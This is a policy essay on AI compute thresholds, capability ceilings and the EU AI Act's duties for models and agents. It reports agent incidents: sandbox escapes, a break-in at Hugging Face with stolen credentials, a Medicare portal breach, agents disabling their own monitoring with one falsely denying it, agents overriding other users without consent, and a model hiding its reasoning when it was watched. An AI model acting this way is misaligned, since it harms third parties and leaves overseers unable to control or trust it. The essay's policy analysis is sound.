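Developers already have their own stopping rules. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, on 7 August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability. The company moved the model into more secure computing environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The rule restricted the model it covered, but the number of chips assigned to OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

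OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 26 August, according to The Rundown AI (2026). The company later released Astra. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

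Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but a company that used an exception written into its framework would arguably still be following it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

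Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay affects only one stage of Anthropic's work, and its competitors can carry on. Anthropic can therefore lose a good part of its lead with hardly any change in when the first dangerous model appears.

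Outsiders also cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. The filing makes it more believable that the schedule changed, because a false statement in it would be a legal risk. However, the company still decides when it has done enough.

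### Would a ceiling be worth its costs?

The main argument for a ceiling is that some mistakes may be permanent. Training produces a model's goals indirectly, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet inspect or correct those goals reliably. A company can recall an ordinary product with a hidden fault, but developers might not get a second attempt with a system able to resist them. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They compare this with nuclear power, which governments regulate strictly to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

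Weak tests strengthen the argument for a compute cap, because a cap does not rely on how a model behaves during testing. A threshold that requires safeguards depends on someone noticing that a model needs them. Astra's testers could not settle whether safeguards were needed, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

A shared ceiling would also let companies slow down without losing ground to rivals. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost", and that it does not know whether other developers follow similar standards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments or rivals to impose limits on the whole field because they cannot safely slow down alone. These companies could also benefit from a limit that kept newcomers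 from catching up.

Amodei opposes a full stop because he considers it infeasible, wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and believes that careful companies can make powerful AI safe. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They conclude that the two countries need a treaty, while Amodei concludes that the United States has only a little time for caution. Much of the disagreement is about whether China would accept and keep such a treaty, and whether good engineering can solve alignment while AI development continues.

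How much benefit a capability ceiling would sacrifice depends on how long it lasts. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour as benefits that could be lost, but they favour cheap preparations now so that governments have the option of slowing down if automated AI research proves as risky as its developers fear. Existing models would still provide some of these benefits. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years, and argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth in the meantime. This argument is much more plausible for a two-year pause than for one that lasts decades.

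The result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries, which makes a ceiling based on tests difficult to enforce. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget raised the strongest models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A law that banned models with a horizon above eight hours would allow or forbid the same model depending on the tester's budget. Developers would then have an incentive to test with a small token budget to stay below the ceiling. Thresholds have this weakness too, but the incentive is stronger under a ceiling because the developer stands to lose the whole model.

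A ceiling would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty that would put an executive council led by the United States and China in charge of everyone's AI research, with authority to inspect data centres and restrict what scientists publish. They accept that this creates some openings for authoritarian control, though they think fewer than an unrestricted race would. The companies that own today's best models would keep them, while the treaty would stop others from training models as capable. Governments might also exempt their own military computers, which their rivals would most want to inspect.

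### How many agents fit under a speed cap?

Most of these limits apply to training. The bans on computing speed in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also restrict how many copies of a model a cluster can run. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. Each token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so one copy needs:

1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 50 tokens per second = 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

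Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, leaves room for:

10^20 ÷ (7 × 10^12) ≈ 14 million copies

That assumes the chips run at full efficiency, which they do not. At 20% of their top speed, the cluster could run a little under 3 million copies. Miotti's lower cap of 10^19 FLOP/s would allow 1.4 million copies at full efficiency. Even the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could in theory run about 2,000.

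The cap does more to slow training. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 116 days. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it takes more than three years. Under Miotti's proposal, the speed limit would therefore constrain a developer in a hurry well before the training limit did.

For agents, the cap matters when the danger comes from their number, as it might if millions of copies were doing AI research or attacking many networks at once. It also makes operators choose between running more copies and giving each copy more computation. But the cap treats a copy that answers questions about late parcels the same as one that searches a company's network for passwords, because both use 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An operator who needs only one agent to break into a network could run millions more without reaching the cap.

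## Do these rules govern what deployed agents do?

Critics make a broader version of the complaint about speed caps: that no rule which picks out models by their compute or tested abilities can tell harmless agents from harmful ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. A threshold or ceiling applies to a property of the model, which the developer has settled before anyone deploys an agent built on it.
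2. Whether the agent does harm also depends on its goal, tools, permissions and surroundings.
3. All of these can vary while the model stays the same.
4. The property that triggers the rule therefore cannot separate agents that act safely from agents that do harm.

### One model in three clinics

Suppose three clinics each build an appointments agent on the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section. In all three, the model misreads a note in the same way and wrongly concludes that a patient no longer needs an urgent scan.

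| What the agent may do | Result of the mistake | Training compute of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and answer questions from staff | A receptionist gets a wrong answer and can check it against the note | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Propose changes for a receptionist to approve | The receptionist has a chance to reject the cancellation | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Change the calendar alone, with instructions to fill every free slot | The patient loses the scan and someone else gets the slot | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

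All three clinics use the same model, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If they switched to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, they would be using one above the threshold. In either case, an inspector could not tell from the training compute which clinic's patient lost the scan.

An agent's surroundings can affect its behavior as much as its permissions do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the vending machine.

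### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link or attachment that does damage when opened. The email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Because the model that writes it isn't given the link or attachment, the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must be outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

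Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model-level work useless, the two sides differ mostly over how much of it to do.

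In the phishing example, an agent that both writes the email and builds the attachment can detect the email's purpose, so its model has better grounds for refusing. But a criminal can divide the job between models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people can combine individually safe models for misuse that none of them could reliably carry out alone.

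Gardhouse and colleagues extend the argument to agents and criticise what they call "artifact-centric" regulation. In their view, the EU's AI Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for an agent that plans, adapts and uses outside tools. Their criticism applies to rules for systems as well as models. For example, an inspector who approves the clinic's scheduling agent in January has not seen the instructions it will get in June or the other agents it will interact with.

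### A trigger is only half of a rule

A compute threshold could determine which companies must monitor their agents, even if training compute cannot identify which agents are dangerous. Many countries use lorry weight in a similar way when they limit how long someone may drive a heavy lorry without a break. The weight does not show whether a driver is tired, but it determines which drivers the limit applies to, and the limit governs how long they drive before resting.

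Some threshold laws already contain duties of this kind. South Korea's law requires operators to monitor and respond to accidents, California's requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to take extensive measures against misuse. A legislature could go further and require every developer above 10^26 operations to keep records of what its own agents do.

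This reply refutes the strongest form of the critics' claim, that a rule triggered by compute cannot govern conduct at all, but two difficulties remain. First, the lorry rule works partly because the haulage company sets the driver's hours, whereas a model's developer usually does not set the permissions of a clinic's agent. Second, compute is a poor guide to where such duties are needed. A record-keeping duty would cover an agent that only reads the calendar if it ran on a very large model, but would miss an agent that cancels scans if it ran on a smaller one.

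### Taking the ability away

A capability ceiling could prevent an act by keeping developers from building any model able to perform it. If no model could find an unknown flaw in a network, no agent could break in that way, whatever its instructions or permissions. For acts that only highly capable models can perform, a ceiling would limit what agents do more firmly than any duty to behave well, as long as governments could enforce it and longer reasoning or better tools did not restore the missing ability.

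But many harmful acts need little ability. Cancelling a scan takes about the same skill as booking one, so a ceiling low enough to prevent the cancellation would also rule out a useful appointments agent. Hacking takes more skill but raises a similar problem, because attackers and the people who maintain the software need the same ability to find flaws.

### Watching and stopping agents

Many agents run on their developer's servers or call a model that does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a potential safety advantage of closed models. An analyst can later review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives much better evidence of bad intent than a single request does. The developer can then close the account.

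OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a developer can also intervene in its own use of agents. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It got around the restrictions on its environment and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to follow the instructions for the benchmark it was working on.

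OpenAI's tests before this internal release had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to keep to its instructions over long jobs. It also added a monitor that reviews an agent's full sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access.

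OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The company worked out the same day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during tests that its monitors did not cover, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Being able to monitor an agent is of little use unless the monitoring is switched on, which a law could require.

A developer also cannot monitor an open model that someone else runs. Even when it hosts the model, it may see an agent cancel a scan without knowing whether the clinic allowed the agent to do so. Monitoring depends on running the servers rather than on the amount of training compute, so a compute threshold only roughly identifies the companies that can do it.

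### What training contributes

An agent gets some of its habits from its model, wherever the agent is deployed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, although the training had concerned other people's choices. Training on documents about how Claude should act and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases similar to the test cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

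Seven months later Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over and another did not, and Lindsey was describing how often training fails to carry over in general. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act in a setting unlike the test.

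Unwanted behaviour can also carry over from training. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the systems around them. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. OpenAI also believes agents learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained them to work in teams.

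Training shapes an agent's conduct, so rules for developers can influence that conduct. But the effect depends on what the developer rewarded, and two companies could each use 10^26 operations for training while rewarding quite different behaviour. A law would have to require tests of conduct in varied settings, because measuring compute cannot replace them.

### The same model in a team

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether good conduct by one agent carries over to a team of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers scored the program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

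The task set two goals that no program could meet together. One was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the other was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program with no false alarms would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

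A second task contradicted any suggestion from these results that more capable models make worse teams. Agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance the number of views against the share of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a ceiling on capability nor a test of a single agent would reliably have selected the models that behave well in teams.

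Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored on average 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after controlling for those three behaviours. This is good evidence about the cause but not proof, because the link was weaker in the news task and the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

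Reorganizing the team restored much of the lost safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent authorized to change any part of the program. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The study covered only Claude models, and a Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

### Agents that serve different people

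The agents in those teams shared one task, but in practice agents will often meet others that work for someone else. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users compete for a shared resource, and tested up to five models in them. In one version, a single "coordinator" agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, as a share of the best achievable outcome.

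| Shared resource | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for computing jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and travel bookings. One user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

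The separate agents often failed because of how messages reached them. In 94% to 99% of completed group orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. The company that runs the ordering platform would have to add such a check, and it may not have trained any model or deployed any of the agents.

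In the clinic, the researchers told each agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, without any change in the model's training compute.

The study also found differences between models, which supports the view that training matters. When agents shared a computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than other runs of the same scenario, so a regulator who looked only at results would have preferred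 the agents that overrode people.

### Four incidents

Experiments use invented patients and budgets. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how thresholds, duties and ceilings relate to harm outside the laboratory.

| Incident | Who ran the agent | Was the model over a threshold? | Duties that applied | Would a ceiling have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in internal hacking tests | Probably over 10^25 FLOP; exact figure unknown | Probably California's rules on internal use | Yes, if it ruled out models of this size |
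| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, in an internal evaluation | Unknown | Probably the same; no Australian duty to notify | Only if it removed skill at finding flaws in websites |
| Weakened monitoring, disclosed October 2026 | OpenAI, apparently in internal work | Unknown | Probably the same, and possibly a duty to report | Probably not |
| Claude Code espionage, autumn 2025 | A state-sponsored group using a public product | Unknown | New EU duties for the developer; criminal law for the attackers | Only if it covered coding models of 2025 |

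Only the espionage campaign involved an agent that the public could use. In the other three incidents, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. Those three should have been the easiest cases for a threshold law, because the company that trained the model also chose the agent's task, tools and permissions.

#### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the agents being tested escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. There they obtained credentials and limited private data, and some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. According to OpenAI, an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also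 took part.

The agents' task strongly influenced what they did. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test. These made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI concludes that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took increasing risks. Others saw the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in, so conduct varied even among agents running the same model.

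The safeguards around the model mattered too. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during these hacking problems, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran inside ChatGPT's usual scaffold with its usual instructions. This is direct evidence that an agent's conduct can change greatly while its model stays the same. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and a hundredfold reduction can still leave many failures. If an agent misbehaved in one run out of 100, it would still misbehave in 100 out of a million runs after the reduction.

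The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, likewise stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in normal deployment. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of what customers' agents usually do.

OpenAI has published no compute figure for the research model. California's law probably covered the company anyway, because it applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Even so, the law probably did not require an incident report, since there were no reported injuries or damage approaching $1 billion. (Bloomberg reported in December that the European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents of this kind.)

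OpenAI then adopted a stricter rule for itself, which requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more capable Astra class, the rule covers every use with tools. The rule uses a capability threshold to trigger a duty to monitor running agents, as defenders of thresholds say the law could. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

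A compute cap of 10^24 FLOP would very probably have prevented the incident by ruling out a model of this size. A ceiling based on capability tests is less reassuring, because checking whether a model exceeds it requires hacking tests, and the intrusion happened during one.

#### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government website in June had no instructions to hack anything. It was looking for public figures for spending on skin-condition medicines in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When it could not find them, it gained access to non-public parts of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and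 Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal holds aggregated figures and no individual medical histories.

OpenAI told ITPro that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models. The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

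No Australian rule required OpenAI to notify the government sooner. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying the government was at their discretion. California's threshold would not have helped much, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident excludes a break-in that injures nobody and does little damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the breach's direct effects minor.

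It is unresolved whether anyone broke existing criminal law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has since promised compulsory reporting and a regulator, and is considering making it an offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model.

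This case is more relevant to customers' agents than the Hugging Face intrusion because the task was ordinary. A deployer might well ask an agent to look up health statistics, and would have no reason to prepare for a break-in. A capability ceiling would have prevented the break-in only by removing the model's ability to find flaws in websites, an ability that website owners also want.

#### The agents that weakened their monitoring

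On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Of the four incidents, this one comes closest to what California requires developers to report, which includes some deception meant to evade monitoring. A false denial looks like deception, but the law covers it only if it materially raises catastrophic risk, which is much less clear here. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, since the state may not know that anything has happened.

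A capability ceiling would probably have made little difference. An agent with access to a monitor's settings may need little skill to change them, so limits on access would address the problem more directly. They would also help the developer keep the oversight needed to stop agents that misbehave in other ways.

#### Espionage with Claude Code

In the autumn of 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues cite it as an example of outsiders turning a capable model into a harmful system that its developer did not foresee. The agent pursued the goal its users had given it, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had gone beyond the goals they were given.

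The EU's duties for developers were new, the Commission could not yet impose fines, and California's law was not yet in force. Both laws require developers to assess and reduce such risks, but they place no duty on a spy who rents the finished model. Criminal law is hard to enforce against people working for a foreign state. Because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, it was better placed than any government to cut off access.

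A ceiling would have mattered only if it had kept models with 2025-level coding ability off the market. Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP might have done that if adopted early enough. But the cap would leave existing models in use, so adopting it after Claude's release would not have taken Claude away from the attackers.

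## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between models and agents?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as models, so the complaint that model rules miss what agents do applies less to it than to the American state laws. Chapter V covers general-purpose models and places the heaviest duties on those with systemic risk, which the law presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Chapter III covers AI systems that are "high-risk" because of their purpose, such as choosing whom to hire. An agent is an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it, so both chapters can apply to it, often with a different company responsible under each.

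The Act does not define an agent. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for companies, the European Commission says the existing definitions are sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary" and that its AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, will consider further strategies if agents need them.

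Nannini and colleagues regard the missing definition as deliberate. Lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do so that the law would not need rewriting whenever designs changed. Osmond and Jego (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that the Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas an agent differs in kind from a chatbot because its software runs the model in a loop and acts on the results. They are right about the engineering, but the Act's definition still includes agents because it covers every level of autonomy.

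### What the model's developer owes

The Act states the duties for models with systemic risk briefly, and the voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers who follow the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. Other developers have to show compliance by other means.

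Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which a model escapes effective human oversight. They must also look for other systemic risks that arise from the model's capabilities. Several risk sources in the Code describe agents, including autonomy, tool use, learning during use, evading oversight and colluding with other AI systems.

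Developers must test the model with tools and a scaffold as well as with single questions. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest giving an agent a long job, such as managing customer requests, and checking whether it takes unintended actions as conditions change. But developers choose the test methods, and AISI's hacking tests showed how much an agent's measured ability depends on the token budget. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and later gains in capability.

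If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It sends the AI Office a framework describing its methods and, by the time the model goes on the market, a report on that model. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late.

After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model, collect information from users and report serious incidents. It must also investigate what went wrong and propose what the regulator should do about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside the company is responsible for these duties. The developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff,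 money, information and computing power.

The Code gives much less detail on how to control an agent that misbehaves. It mentions protocols for communication between agents and ways to identify them, but developers may choose other safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues find almost nothing in it about emergency stops or other specific ways to intervene. They think its safeguards work better against a single harmful request than against an agent that gradually shifts to a bad strategy during a long task.

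### When an agent counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product route covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that EU law requires an outside body to check for safety, such as some medical devices. The purpose route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which are in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, and democratic processes. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent that screens CVs clearly falls under Annex III.

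"Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of an agent is the firm that builds it, which may not be the developer of the model. A general-purpose agent has no single purpose, which has caused some confusion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the argument that users define the purpose by choosing what to do with the tool, and so may take on a provider's duties if they choose a high-risk use.

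The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more of the responsibility on the seller. If a firm presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Terms of service that prohibit use in hiring do not prevent this classification if the firm's advertising or examples promote that use. The firm classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities.

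Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that under the draft, having a person approve each decision does not change a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. The firm adds that the draft counts several agents as a single system when their joint output materially influences the decision, so a company cannot avoid the classification by having one agent read CVs, another rank them and a third write the rejections.

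These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Some cases will remain hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. Lawmakers had not yet finished the Act at that time, so the share may be lower now.

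The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the main ones: assess and reduce the risks of the specific product, document it in detail, confirm that it meets the Act's requirements, attach the EU's CE mark and register it in a public database. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. For most systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and no regulator approves the product before sale.

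Deployers have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep logs and tell the people affected. Providers must specify measures for human oversight, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put those measures in place. The deployer decides which tools an agent may use and what it may do unasked, so the lighter duties fall on the company with perhaps the most control over the agent's conduct.

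### Sixteen months with one layer missing

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

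| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency for agents that deal with people or generate content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities already apply to every agent, whatever its purpose or training compute. But the EU will enforce detailed rules on powerful models without the corresponding rules on high-risk agents for 16 months longer than lawmakers first intended. During that period, the critics' complaint applies nearly as well to the EU as to California.

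### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a firm with 12 employees sells an office agent built on a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A hotel chain buys the agent to sort email and book meeting rooms, then uses it to rank 400 applicants for receptionist jobs.

The model's developer has the systemic-risk duties whether or not it knows about the hotel chain. It must also give the small firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The small firm is the provider of the agent, but it does not become a provider of the model because it does no training of its own.

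The duties of the firm and the hotel chain depend largely on how the firm described its product. If the website promises help with "any office task", the draft guidelines would treat hiring as one of the agent's purposes. The agent is then high-risk from its first sale, and the firm has the full provider duties even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. The hotel chain, as a deployer, must assign a competent person to oversee the rankings, monitor the agent and tell applicants about it.

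Now suppose the firm consistently rules out hiring and every other high-risk use in its contracts, instructions and advertising. The agent is not high-risk when the hotel chain buys it. If the chain then uses it to rank job applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, so it must document and certify software it did not write.

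To help companies in this position, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known faults and give the new provider technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The small firm did specify this, so the rule doesn't require it to help the hotel chain.

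The duty to help a customer who changes a product's purpose is more useful for narrow products than for general-purpose agents. A firm that sells a general-purpose agent without excluding high-risk uses is probably a high-risk provider already, and one that clearly excludes them does not have to help. But if the firm had sold only a tool for booking meetings and never mentioned hiring, it would have to help a customer who adapted the tool to choose among job applicants.

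| Company | Agent sold for any office task | Hiring consistently ruled out | If the model falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests for systemic risks, reduces them, reports incidents, informs the firm | The same | Keeps only the basic duties for general-purpose models |
| Small firm | Full duties of a high-risk provider | Transparency rules and the Act's bans | No change |
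| Hotel chain | Duties of a deployer | Duties of a high-risk provider as well | No change |

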